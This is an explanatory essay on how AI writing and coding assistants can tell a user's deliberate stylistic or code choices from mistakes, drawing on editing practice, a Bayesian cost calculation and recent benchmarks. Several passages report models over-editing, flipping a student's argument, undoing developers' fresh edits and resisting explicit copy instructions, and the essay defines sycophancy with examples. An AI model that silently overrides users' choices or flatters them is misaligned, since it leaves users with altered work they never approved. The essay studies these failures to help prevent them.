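# When an AI assistant should preserve a user's deliberate departures from the norm

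## What a deliberate departure is and what an assistant can do with it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program that responds to requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model (LLM), which produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Over a billion people use LLMs every week, and *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that they use them most often for help with writing. Some want the commas in an email checked, while others want a chapter continued or a script repaired. In each case the assistant starts from work somebody has already done, and some of it will look odd.

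A norm here is a convention that readers or tools would expect the work to follow, such as starting sentences with capitals or using "debt" to refer to money. A departure is a feature of the user's work that breaks such a convention. It is deliberate if the user chose it, or would stand by it when somebody pointed it out. The second condition matters because writers make many choices without putting them into words. A novelist may never have thought "sentence fragment here" and will still put the fragment back when an editor supplies the missing verb.

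### Slips, choices and habits

The same sentence, "he don't know," can come about in different ways. The writer may have changed "they" to "he" and accidentally left the verb as it was. A novelist may be showing how a character talks. Or the sentence may be ordinary grammar in the writer's own dialect, in which case it follows a norm, though not the one the reader had in mind.

Language teachers have sorted such mistakes for decades. TeachingEnglish, a website for teachers, separates slips, which come from tiredness or nerves, from errors, which come from not knowing something. A learner who says "I buyed a new book" because nobody has taught her that "buy" is irregular has made an error. The University of Birmingham's *Errors and second language acquisition* includes a finer scale by the linguist Carl James, which ranks mistakes by how much help the learner needs to fix them. Learners catch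 slips themselves when they reread. They can fix other mistakes after a nudge, or after a teacher points to the place and names the problem. They cannot fix true errors until they have learned more.

James built the scale for classrooms, but it can also be applied to deliberate departures, which fall beyond its end. No amount of prompting or teaching leads the writer to change the feature, because the writer already knows the rule and does not want to follow it here.

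Habits are harder to classify. The Birmingham page describes "interlanguage," the system of rules that a second-language learner builds, which matches neither the first language nor the new one and is often remarkably regular. So a feature can be regular without anyone having chosen it. Habits can also come from a house style. When a reader asked The Chicago Manual of Style why a *New York Times* headline had an apostrophe in "G.I.'s," the editors replied that the *Times* follows *Times* style. Software teams also have house styles for naming and layout. Whether a habit counts as deliberate depends on what the user would say about it. A dialect speaker may well defend "he don't" in a memoir, while a second-language writer applying for a job may want to remove every trace of their first language.

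### An essay in lower case

Suppose a user pastes an essay into an assistant and asks for help getting it ready to post. The essay is all in lower case and spells "their" as "thier." The writer uses "debt" for favors as well as money, so a ride to the airport puts the passenger in debt. The writer claims, without hedging, that friends should never fully settle what they owe one another, a view few readers will share. The user also includes a short script that downloads the survey figures cited in the essay. If the download fails, the script retries seven times, and no comment explains why it uses that number.

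| Feature | Kind | Convention it breaks | What a reflexive "fix" looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capitals | Style | Capitals open sentences and mark names | Capitals everywhere |
| "Debt" includes favors | Terms | Debt is money owed | "Obligation," or a claim about money only |
| Minority thesis, no hedging | Argument | Writers soften contested claims | "Some might argue," plus a paragraph for the other side |
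| Seven retries | Code | Programmers avoid or explain unusual constants | Three retries, or a library's default |
| "thier" | Plain error | Spelling | "their" |

The features of a deliberate departure depend on one another. If an assistant changes "debt" to "obligation," the essay loses its point, because the writer's argument depends on treating loans and favors as the same kind of thing. The script alone doesn't show why its writer chose seven attempts. The server may sleep when idle and regularly need six attempts to wake up, or the writer may like the number.

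Only "thier" is easy to judge, and even that depends on where it appears. Editors Canada's *Professional Editorial Standards 2024* (2024), which describes what Canadian editors should be able to do, says copy editors should ask whether a misspelling in a quotation was in the original. If the writer were quoting a grandfather's letter, the misspelling could be the grandfather's rather than the writer's.

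### Four responses and two failures

An assistant can keep an odd feature silently, which suits the lower case because the writer already knows about it. It can keep the feature and flag it by mentioning it once, for instance with a line noting that the seven retries are still there and that a comment would help the next reader. It can ask about the feature, which makes sense when the answer changes the work. For example, if the user wants a new section that adds up what a typical person owes, the assistant needs to know how airport rides go into the total. Or it can correct the feature, as with "thier."

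Each response causes a problem when it is the wrong one. If the assistant stays silent about an accidental misspelling, the error remains in the published essay. A flag gives the user only one more line to read, but twenty flags try the user's patience, and a question stops the work until the user replies. A wrong correction is often the worst, because a user who gets back a clean page may never notice it. The right response to each feature depends on the evidence that the user intended it and on the harm a wrong guess would do.

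*A Quick Guide to Editing*, by Chong, Demirci and colleagues, describes a similar but less detailed set of options that some organizations use, "fix/ignore/query", in which "query" covers both flagging and asking. An assistant should treat these two separately, since a flag needs no reply. Askell and Carlsmith draw a similar distinction in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave. They want the model to point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, without necessarily fixing them.

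An assistant can err in two opposite directions. One is normalization, which means changing a user's work toward the usual form when the user did not ask for that. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) uses the word to describe how three leading models changed personal stories, expanding contractions and turning informal phrasing into standard prose. The word applies equally well to softening a thesis or tidying a script.

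Over-editing, a related fault, is changing more of a text or program than the request requires. In an example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for them. The researchers gave a Claude Haiku model the draft and an expert's feedback, and asked for a grammar edit. The model dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that America is not ready because the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, a reason that supports the opposite conclusion. Edit fidelity is how far an edit leaves alone everything the request did not concern. Users can try to raise it with a preservation instruction, a line in which they ask the model to keep the original wording, voice or code where it can. In one prompt, for example, van Nuenen asked for improvement "while preserving the author's voice and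 emotional tone."

Sycophancy is the opposite failure, agreeing with or praising a user in ways that sacrifice truth or the user's interests. An assistant would be sycophantic if it called "thier" a charming touch, or if it called the argument airtight when the user had asked for its weak points. Deference, by contrast, means following the user's decision on matters that are the user's to decide, which include whether to use capital letters but not what the survey found. Avoiding one failure does not prevent the other, and an assistant can commit both in a single reply by praising the essay's fearless voice and returning a version with capitals and hedges added.

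### How copyeditors handle it

Human copyeditors usually decide how much to change before they start. The Bay Area Editors' Forum's *Editorial Services Guide* distinguishes light, medium and heavy copyediting. In a light edit, the editor corrects spelling, grammar and punctuation, makes details such as hyphenation consistent, and leaves clumsy transitions alone. In a heavy edit, the editor cuts wordiness, moves sentences and may propose new wording for problems they would only flag in a medium edit. NLR's *Levels of Edit*, from a US national laboratory, begins with an even lighter "fatal-flaw" edit for typos, grammar and misnumbered pages or figures.

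A level of edit limits how much an editor changes, but it doesn't settle whether a lower-case "i" is an error. An editor doing a light edit by rote would capitalize every one in the essay. Editors Canada partly addresses this in its standards. It tells editors who are improving a passage to "change only what is required," to keep the style in line with the author's goals, and to know when punctuation rules allow exceptions, as in fiction or advertising copy. But it leaves editors to judge when to query a problem and when to just fix it.

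Editors ask by sending the author a note, called a query. One editor of academic prose wanted to change "Medievals think" to "Medieval philosophers think" and wrote to The Chicago Manual of Style. Its editors replied that the original was not incorrect and that adding the noun risked changing the meaning. If the phrase was unclear, they said, the editor should press the writer. Another correspondent was editing a military history whose author insisted on numerals for all army units. The Chicago editors thought the author was right and added that there is little point in fighting a strong preference that is "reasonable and harmless." This is deference in the sense above, limited to preferences that meet those two conditions.

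Editors record such decisions in a style sheet, a running list of the choices that govern one manuscript. In *The Importance of Style Sheets* (2010), published by SFWA, an association of science fiction and fantasy writers, a copyeditor describes noting the author's preferred spellings and the page where each first appears. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Manuscript Preparation, Copyediting, and Proofreading* recommends style sheets to an editor of informal summaries as a way to "keep track of rules you decide to bend." The record also helps keep the next person from undoing these choices. According to the Australian Government Style Manual's *Editing and proofreading*, proofreaders check apparent errors against the style sheet and query them rather than change the content. A style sheet for the essay on debt would need only three lines: lower case throughout, "debt" includes favors, no hedging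 of the thesis.

When all this fails, the author can write "stet" beside a change to restore the original. The word is Latin for "let it stand," and Merriam-Webster dates its use as an English verb to 1875. In *Let's Talk About Stets*, the novelist and editor Charles (2016) explains that authors can also issue a stet in advance. In Charles's sample note, the author explains that the character Silas uses nonstandard grammar as character voice, and asks the editor to leave it throughout but flag any place where a reader might not understand.

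Charles also shows that a small edit can do harm. In one example, a character says "You're—" and another woman interrupts with her own name, "Natalie." An editor following a blanket rule about incomplete speech changes the dash to an ellipsis, and the first woman now seems to trail off because she cannot remember whom she slept with. Charles does not automatically side with authors, though, and says they should ask themselves whether their bad grammar was a conscious choice, "or does your grammar just suck?"

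Writing "stet" beside unwanted changes takes work, and that work falls to the author. In Jericho Writers' *Stet stet stettety stet*, a novelist describes a copyeditor who kept adding verbs to deliberate fragments, and jokingly exaggerates the number of refusals this required to about a million. Those changes were marked, so the novelist could see what to refuse. When an assistant returns a rewritten essay without marking its changes, the writer has to compare the two versions line by line to find them.

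### How developers train a model

Editors learn these manners on the job, while a model learns them in training. In the first stage, called pre-training, developers train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next from the words so far. When someone later uses the model, it works from a prompt, which includes the user's request, the pasted essay, and any standing instructions from the company that runs the product. If the writer's reasons for a departure aren't in the prompt, the model has to infer them from the essay.

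In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model sample requests with good responses and adjust it to make similar responses more likely. For editing, a sample might pair a rough paragraph with a corrected one. Whoever prepares the samples decides, perhaps without thinking about it, whether the corrected paragraph keeps the quirks of the rough one.

Preference training teaches a model to produce the responses that raters prefer. TDWI's *Constitutional AI* (2026) describes the common form, in which humans judge the model's outputs; other developers use AI raters for some or all of the judging. A rater who compares two edits of the lower-case essay is seldom the person who wrote it.

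Reinforcement learning is a more general method that lets a model try things, scores the results, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. Preference training often works this way, with a second model that supplies the score by predicting the raters' verdicts. The score can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. If the test for the download script only checks that the file arrives, and the server happens to be awake, a script with three retries gets the same score as one with seven.

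## How to tell a choice from a mistake

Writers seldom say which of their departures from the norm are deliberate. The user with the essay on debt asks only for help getting it ready to post, and doesn't mention the lower case. That silence tells an assistant very little. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, which are AI systems that read files and run programs as they work through a task in many steps. In 56% of the sessions, the opening instruction left out something the work turned out to need. A user who forgets to state a requirement can just as easily forget to say that the lower case is deliberate. The assistant therefore has to estimate how likely a feature is to be deliberate, and then act while it is still unsure.

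### What counts as evidence

A cue is useful if it turns up more often with choices than with mistakes. An explicit statement, such as "please keep the lower case," is the strongest cue because almost nobody makes one by accident. But it applies only to what the user mentions, so a user who asks to keep the lower case may still want "thier" corrected.

Consistency suggests a choice because slips are irregular. A tired writer drops some capitals and types others, so a writer who leaves out every one, even in names, is probably following a rule. But consistency doesn't distinguish a choice from an error the writer believes is correct. Someone who thinks "thier" is the right spelling will write it every time, and a learner who doesn't know "bought" will keep writing "buyed."

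A writer's skill elsewhere in a text can help rule out ignorance as the reason for a departure from the norm. If an essay without capital letters uses semicolons and long subordinate clauses well, its writer knows about capitals and didn't leave them out through ignorance. The same skill is weaker evidence that "thier" is deliberate, because plenty of good writers misspell one or two words all their lives.

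Genre gives the assistant an initial indication of whether a departure is deliberate. All-lowercase text is common in poems, personal posts and chat messages but rare in cover letters. A sentence fragment in a novel is probably there for rhythm, while one in a grant report may be left over from an unfinished revision.

A comment that explains an odd number in code is explicit evidence that the programmer chose it. Many programmers also run a linter, which scans code and warns about suspicious constructions. A programmer who disagrees with a warning can add a marker that turns it off for that line. The marker shows that somebody saw the warning and overruled it, much as "stet" does in a margin. A marker that turns off every warning in a file is weaker evidence, because the programmer may never have looked at the line in question.

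The history of a piece of work can show whether a departure was deliberate when the work itself doesn't. If earlier versions of a download script show that the user changed the number of retries from three to seven, the seven is almost certainly a choice, even if nobody knows the reason for it. A user's past rejection of a correction is even stronger evidence. If an assistant capitalized a user's last essay and the user changed it back to lower case, the lower case is deliberate, at least in essays of that kind, though the user may want standard capitalization in a job application.

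### Flouting a rule and failing to follow it

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of why people read meaning into broken rules. He proposed that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate by following certain maxims: give as much information as the purpose needs, say what you have grounds to believe, be relevant, and be clear. Speakers may break a maxim quietly, in which case they are liable to mislead. They may openly decline to cooperate ("my lips are sealed"), or have to break one maxim to keep another. They may also flout a maxim, breaking it so blatantly that the hearer can't attribute it to deceit and looks for what the speaker meant by it.

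In one of Grice's examples, a reviewer writes that Miss X "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" of a song, instead of writing that she sang it. Readers notice the longer wording and conclude that the performance was awful. An assistant asked to tighten the review might change the phrase to "sang" and remove the insult.

A speaker can flout a maxim only if they were able to follow it, so skill elsewhere is evidence that a departure was deliberate. Grice reasons the same way about a couplet by William Blake that has two double meanings. He concludes that they are deliberate partly because the poet is sophisticated, which is the cue of skill, and partly because the ambiguity is "kept up" through the lines, which is the cue of consistency.

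Grice's idea fits some departures better than others. A speaker who flouts a rule wants the hearer to notice, and the lower case may well work that way. The seven retries aren't addressed to anybody and look more like a clash, in which the programmer broke a convention to protect something more important. If the server needs six attempts before it responds, the usual three retries won't be enough. An assistant that looks only for a message behind an oddity will miss departures made for purely practical reasons.

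Psychologists of language have a second account, which also covers plain mistakes. In noisy-channel models, a reader treats a sentence as a possibly garbled copy of what the writer meant. The reader weighs how plausible each possible message is and how likely it was to come out as the words on the page. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) adds the form the writer normally uses for a message and how reliably they stick to it. A dialect sentence such as "He don't know" therefore needs no correction if the writer always says it that way.

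There is some evidence that people read this way. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until you try to say what it means. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) reports that some such sentences fool readers more than others, and that a model based on the probabilities of the plausible alternatives can account for the differences.

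The method depends on estimating well what this particular writer would mean. The essay claims that friends should never fully settle what they owe one another. A reader who knew only what most people think might conclude that "never" was a slip for "always," which would be a reasonable guess in a two-line email. But this writer spends the whole essay defending the claim, so an assistant that still judges it by the average person's opinions will mistake the thesis for an error and change it.

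### A calculation with invented numbers

Bayes' rule combines a starting estimate with evidence. The figures below are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose that 30% of the all-lower-case essays and near misses that users bring to an assistant are that way on purpose, and that carelessness explains the rest. Suppose also that a deliberate writer keeps the lower case up perfectly 95% of the time, and a careless one 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 such essays, 300 are deliberate, and 285 of those are perfectly consistent. The other 700 are careless, and 35 of those happen to be perfectly consistent too. An assistant looking at a perfectly consistent essay is therefore looking at one of 320, of which 285 are deliberate:

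P(deliberate | consistent) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.285 / 0.32 ≈ 0.89

One cue has raised the estimate from 0.3 to 0.89, and further cues work the same way. If careful semicolons are three times as common among deliberate writers as among careless ones, finding them raises the estimate to about 0.96.

The result is sensitive to the 5% figure for careless writers. Some people type on phones with automatic capitals switched off and never think about it, so their essays are consistently lowercase too. If they raise that figure to 40%, the probability that the choice was deliberate drops from 0.89 to about 0.50. Cues can also overlap. A single keyboard setting would produce two hundred sentences without a capital, so an assistant that counts each sentence as separate evidence will be far too confident.

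### When to correct, ask or keep

The right action depends on both the probability p that the feature is deliberate and the harm each possible error would do. Suppose we score the harm as 5 for changing something the user chose, 1 for leaving a mistake in place, and 0.5 for asking, whatever the answer. The 5 reflects the risk that the user never notices the change.

| Response | Cost if deliberate | Cost if a mistake | Average cost |
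|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 0 | 5p |
| Ask | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keep | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |

Let p be the probability that a departure is deliberate. The assistant should correct the departure when p is below 0.1, because the expected loss from correcting, 5p, is then less than the 0.5 lost by asking. It should keep the departure when p is above 0.5, because the expected loss from keeping, 1 − p, is then less than 0.5. In between, it should ask. The lower case has a p of 0.89, so the assistant should keep it. The expected loss from keeping it is 0.11, compared with 0.5 for asking and about 4.5 for correcting.

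*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this approach to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was middling, and opened the calendar when it was high. Horvitz also described how the thresholds should change with circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in other work, so the program should need more confidence before it acts. Users could also set the thresholds themselves, an option few writing assistants offer for edits.

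Suppose 1% of misspellings like "thier" are deliberate. The writer uses the spelling throughout, but there is perhaps an 80% chance that someone who had learned the word wrong would do the same, so this consistency raises the estimate only to about 1.2%. Correcting the word is clearly best. If the same misspelling appeared in a quotation from the grandfather's letter, the chance that it belonged there might be 40%, and the assistant should ask.

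With the seven retries, the losses change more than the probability does. If the server needs them, cutting the number breaks the script, which might be a loss of 20. If the number is arbitrary, leaving it wastes a few seconds now and then, which might be a loss of 0.1. The expected loss from keeping the number is therefore at most 0.1, which is less than the 0.5 for asking a question, and correcting it is better only if p is below about 0.005. The assistant should keep the seven even if it suspects the writer picked the number at random. It should flag the number and suggest a comment only if that would help the next reader of the code.

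In other cases, flagging is often better than asking. Suppose the user spends 0.2 reading a flag and another 0.3 fixing the feature if it was a mistake. The user then spends at most 0.5 on average, and less whenever the feature might be a choice. Asking is better when the assistant is about to build on the answer, as with the new section that totals what people owe.

The range of probabilities in which the assistant should ask narrows as questions become more burdensome. If a question has a burden of c, asking is best when the probability that a feature is deliberate is between c/5 and 1 − c. At a burden of 0.1, which might be right for a one-click choice in a chat window, that range is 0.02 to 0.9. At 0.8 it is 0.16 to 0.2, and above about 0.83 it disappears. The assistant then corrects any feature with less than a one in six chance of being deliberate and keeps the rest, so most of the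 features it would have asked about if questions were less burdensome stay as they are.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of asking questions during long agent tasks: a question interrupts the user, it delays the work until the answer arrives, and too many questions wear down trust. An agent that stops at midnight to ask about a retry count may get no more work done until morning.

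Pu and colleagues also tested whether a model considers how much its questions burden the user. They removed key details from tasks and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of its user. When the user was a supervisor waiting in the session to answer, the model asked 266 questions over 300 trials. When the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124. Being able to ask raised its score by 25.6 points with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive, so the extra questions it asked the supervisor helped, though less per question than the ones it still asked the executive. Models can evidently adjust how much they ask when told how disruptive a question would be, but users rarely tell them.

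An agent can often look for evidence before it asks the user. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most timed-out payments had gone through and only the reply was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The agent can learn this from the logs without asking anyone. A server log showing downloads that succeeded on the sixth attempt would just as easily settle whether the seven retries were deliberate.

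### How well models read a developer's edits

Programmers often accept a block of AI-written code and then edit it by hand, and each edit is evidence of what they want. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) presents DECODE, a collection of about 53,600 of these edits from 1,141 developers, gathered through an extension to a popular code editor. Over half of the edits changed what the code did. Another 10% customized it, for instance by renaming a variable or changing a fixed value. Changing the number of retries from three to seven would be an edit of this kind.

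The researchers then gave models the original AI code and the developer's first edit, asked them to predict the final version, and scored each prediction by its similarity to the actual one. One measure counts the single-character changes needed to turn the prediction into the actual version, and two others compare structure and meaning more loosely. The files had no tests, so the researchers couldn't check whether the predicted code worked.

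They warn that a high score shows agreement with what the developer did, but doesn't prove that the model understood why. For example, if a developer renames one variable in a forty-line function, a model that returns the function with the old name scores close to perfect, even though it missed the only change the developer wanted. A model could also understand the aim but lose points for writing the code differently. Training smaller models on the edits raised their similarity scores by very different amounts. On one of the looser measures, a Gemma model gained 0.32, while a Qwen model that started much higher gained 0.01.

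To test more directly whether models follow a developer's intent, Liang and colleagues wrote 15 small Python problems and graded the answers against rubrics that gave the lowest mark for undoing the developer's edit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 did best, averaging 0.71 and 0.69 out of 1. In 71% of their errors, the leading models as a group undid the developer's edit and restored the original AI code. In one problem, a developer had begun typing a comment inside a loop. DeepSeek deleted the comment and made the loop more efficient, which nobody had asked for. The leading models also changed an average of 3.5 lines that should have stayed the same, compared with 1.5 for the smaller models trained on DECODE.

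With only fifteen problems, the percentages could differ a good deal on another set. These problems also can't show whether a model responds to evidence of choice itself. Testing that would require matched pairs of problems that differ only in that evidence. The main error is still striking, because the models treated a user's fresh edit as a mistake to fix, when such an edit is about as clear a sign of choice as an assistant gets.

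Training on the edits introduced a different weakness in the smaller models, which became too likely to keep the developer's code as it was. Leaving an unfinished edit unchanged accounted for 26% of the errors. The smaller models' best correctness score was 0.53, well below those of the leading models.

Trusting every user edit would be a mistake. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) planted plausible edits that conflicted with the task's requirements, each with a message presenting it as the user's work. An agent could still finish the task if it reworked the conflicting code. The average success rate of nine models fell by 7.7 percentage points, and in 63.3% of the failed runs the agent had kept the conflicting code. The drop ranged from 1.3 points for GPT 5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. The stronger agents mostly noticed that the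 edit and the task were incompatible. When an edit conflicts with the task, knowing that it is deliberate is not enough to decide what to do with it, and the agent has to tell the user about the conflict.

### How well models judge when to ask

Researchers have mostly tested whether models ask clarifying questions by removing information from a request and checking whether the model asks for it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 programming and database tasks this way, each with three to five gaps that the model could fill only by asking. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. No model solved more than 10% of the programming tasks when it had to decide what to ask.

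A task counted as solved only if the model filled every gap, so part of the collapse comes from all-or-nothing scoring. The separate scores for questions are more informative. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 found 22.7% of the gaps, and about half of its questions addressed one. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59.2%, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. GPT-5.4 guesses too much and Gemini 3.1 Pro asks too many irrelevant questions, so they would need different corrections.

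Agents also time their questions poorly. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested when missing information still helps by supplying it at set points during a task. On one set of tasks, agents that learned the real goal a tenth of the way through succeeded 78% of the time, against 40% for agents that never learned it. Agents that learned it three tenths of the way through succeeded 50% of the time, and by seven tenths the information no longer helped. When the models decided for themselves whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked something in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and their first questions came around the middle of the work. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An assistant that needs to know what "debt" includes should ask before writing the first sentence of the new section.

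The weakness persists in newer models. In a study published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.6-Sol. The user in each task didn't know some of the requirements, but the project's files and records contained them. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate was 53 points lower than when it had the full requirements, and that was the smallest drop among the eight leading models. In most failures, the agent could have done the work but misused the evidence, and some agents never opened the decisive record.

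Telling a model to ask more doesn't fix this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They trained a model with two separate rewards, one for asking at the right time and one for asking a useful question. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) values a question by how much the answer improves the model's estimate of the user's real goal. If a user has twice restored the lower case, asking whether they meant it has no value by this measure.

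The training results are encouraging. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a model that asks for clarification on 85.6% of vague requests and correctly judges whether a question is needed for 83.95% of all requests, vague and clear. The second number matters more, because a model that asked about everything would score 100% on the first. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model that matched GPT-5's success on software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1, by favoring questions that were relevant to the task and that users could answer.

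All of this research concerns missing information, but a deliberate departure doesn't look like a gap. The script specifies a number of retries, and the essay has a thesis. Pu and colleagues found something related when they compared ways of hiding information. A vague phrase such as "an appropriate color" often led agents to a confident wrong guess, whereas deleting the phrase made it easier to see that something was missing. A model that has learned to detect missing information may still fail to check information that is present but strange.

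### Users who have not made up their minds

Users may often have no definite intention, though the whole calculation depends on there being one. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that people doing open-ended work find out what they want by looking at results. In its example, a user asks for a personal essay with a "unique" tone but can't say which tone, so asking them at the start doesn't help. They find one draft too emotional and the next too distant, and only then realize that they want something restrained but still revealing.

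The experiments support this, at least for new work. When a Llama model was prompted to help simulated users discover their intentions, it mostly asked questions they couldn't answer and did worse than without the prompt. A Qwen model with the same prompt offered concrete options instead and did better on creative writing. The simulation favors the theory somewhat, because each simulated user had a hidden set of preferences that the right option would reveal.

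The objection is weaker when the work already exists. The writer of the essay on debt has made hundreds of small decisions, and any departure they would stand by counts as deliberate. Stated preferences also seem fairly stable. Kim and colleagues read 75 conversations between real people and their models and found a genuine reversal of preference in only four. Those sessions lasted about fifteen minutes on average, so they can't show what a writer would think a week later.

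Users have no view about some features of their work. Someone who wrote seven retries may have no opinion on whether it should be six. Wrongly keeping or wrongly changing such a feature does little harm, so the assistant should leave it alone and save its questions for choices that matter. If a choice does matter and the user is undecided, the assistant will get a better answer by showing two versions of a paragraph, such as one with capitals and one without, than by asking about style.

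Some users haven't decided what they want, which is another reason for an assistant not to correct first and wait for complaints. Kim and colleagues point out that people find it hard to move away from a polished result once they have seen it, and that an assistant has more influence over users who arrive without a direction. A user who accepts a capitalized essay may have wanted capitals or may have stopped thinking about it. If the assistant then treats that acceptance as evidence of what the user will want next time, it may be learning from a preference it created.

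## Why language models pull work toward the usual form

When an AI assistant misjudges a departure from the norm, it usually errs by undoing it. When the leading models that Liang and colleagues tested made errors, they usually undid a developer's recent edit and restored the AI's version. Four causes could explain this tendency. Pretraining gives a model strong expectations about how sentences go, and preference training rewards familiar text. Rewriting a whole passage risks losing every oddity in it, and work in an unfamiliar style seems to get extra edits. Each cause has experimental support, but most of the evidence comes from artificial tests or from text that a model wrote from scratch. None of the studies below measured how much each cause contributes when an assistant edits a person's own work.

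### Strong expectations from pretraining

The word "priors" appears far more often in pretraining text than the typo "prios." If someone asks a model to copy a sentence containing "prios," the prompt calls for the typo, but the model's training favors "priors." Three contestants built a test of this conflict, called Resisting Correction, for the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results.

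Each of the test's 7,344 examples contains an instruction to repeat the input, a few sentences copied correctly, and then a sentence with something slightly off, such as a typo, a plural where a singular belongs, or a famous quotation with one word changed. A copy of this last sentence is already written up to the odd word, and the researchers check whether the model gives a higher probability to the odd word or the normal one. The task is trivial for people, and those who checked a sample agreed with the intended answer every time.

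When told to copy a sentence containing an odd word, small models usually repeated the word. Larger models, which predict ordinary text better, more often corrected it. This pattern, in which performance falls as models grow, is called inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models predict grammatical sentences more strongly, which makes it harder for even a direct instruction to copy to override that prediction.

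Memo Trap, another winner, uses phrases that models are likely to have memorized. In one of its 936 examples, the prompt calls for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy." The right answer is "heavy" rather than the memorized "fonder." In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as the models got larger. GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model and below random guessing. The organizers point out that the test is flawed, because a model that chose the memorized word might have gone on to write a longer ending that still followed the instruction. A third winning task showed a similar decline when the prompt redefined a common symbol.

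The writer of the essay on debt could easily set such a trap by titling it "both a borrower and a lender be," which reverses a well-known line from *Hamlet*. A model with a strong memory of the original may change the title back to "neither a borrower nor a lender be."

These results are now dated, and even at the time researchers disputed where the trend was going. Wei, Tay and Le (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the contest's tasks on PaLM, a Google model family whose largest model took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. On ten of the eleven tasks, performance fell with size and then rose again at the largest size. But on five of the nine U-shaped tasks scored by accuracy, the largest PaLM still did little better than chance. For Resisting Correction, McKenzie and colleagues saw signs of a recovery in four model families, but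 the largest model beat the smallest in only one of them.

Changing the prompt helped more than increasing the model's size. Wei and colleagues also tried a quotation-copying task with chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In their worked example, the answer to "All that glisters is not glib" begins by describing the text as a copy of the "potentially modified quote." With prompts of this kind, the largest PaLM copied every quotation correctly. So the model could copy the odd word, but it seems to have needed a prompt indicating that the word might belong there.

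The contest results show that expectations from pretraining can override an explicit instruction to copy. They don't show how often this happens in current assistants, because the models are at least three years old and most had no training as assistants. The contest does offer some evidence about assistants, since inverse scaling on Resisting Correction was stronger in two model families that developers had fine-tuned using human ratings. This surprised the organizers, because such training is supposed to make models better at following instructions. They caution that they didn't present the prompts as conversations, the format one of these families was trained on, which may have affected its scores.

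### Raters who favor familiar text

One explanation for that result lies in the ratings. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and tend to judge easily processed text as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters bring this "typicality bias" to preference training. They model the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

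reward(x, y) = quality(x, y) + α · log p(y | x) + noise(x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that a pretrained model gives the response, used as a measure of how typical the text is. If α is zero, raters care only about quality. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally good responses gets the higher reward.

Preference training usually maximizes this reward while penalizing the model for moving away from its pretrained behavior. Call the strength of the penalty β. The best solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/β). Since the reward contains α · log p, that factor contains another p raised to the power α/β, and the result is

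p\*(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality(x, y)/β)

An exponent above 1 shifts probability from unlikely responses to likely ones. Suppose a pretrained model would return an essay with capitals 90% of the time and in lower case 10%, and raters think the two equally good but have a mild preference for the familiar one. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, so the trained model capitalizes about 98.8% of the time. Halving the penalty, β, raises the exponent to 3 and the figure to about 99.9%.

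To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of model responses that raters scored separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, they found that the more predictable response tended to get the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities, with a standard error of 0.07 in both cases. Going from clearly less predictable than its rival to clearly more predictable (one standard deviation either side of the average gap) raised a response's chance of getting the higher helpfulness score by 17 to 19 percentage points.

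In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more predictable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is less direct because the comparisons don't control for correctness, and AI raters supplied some or all of the judgments in two of the datasets.

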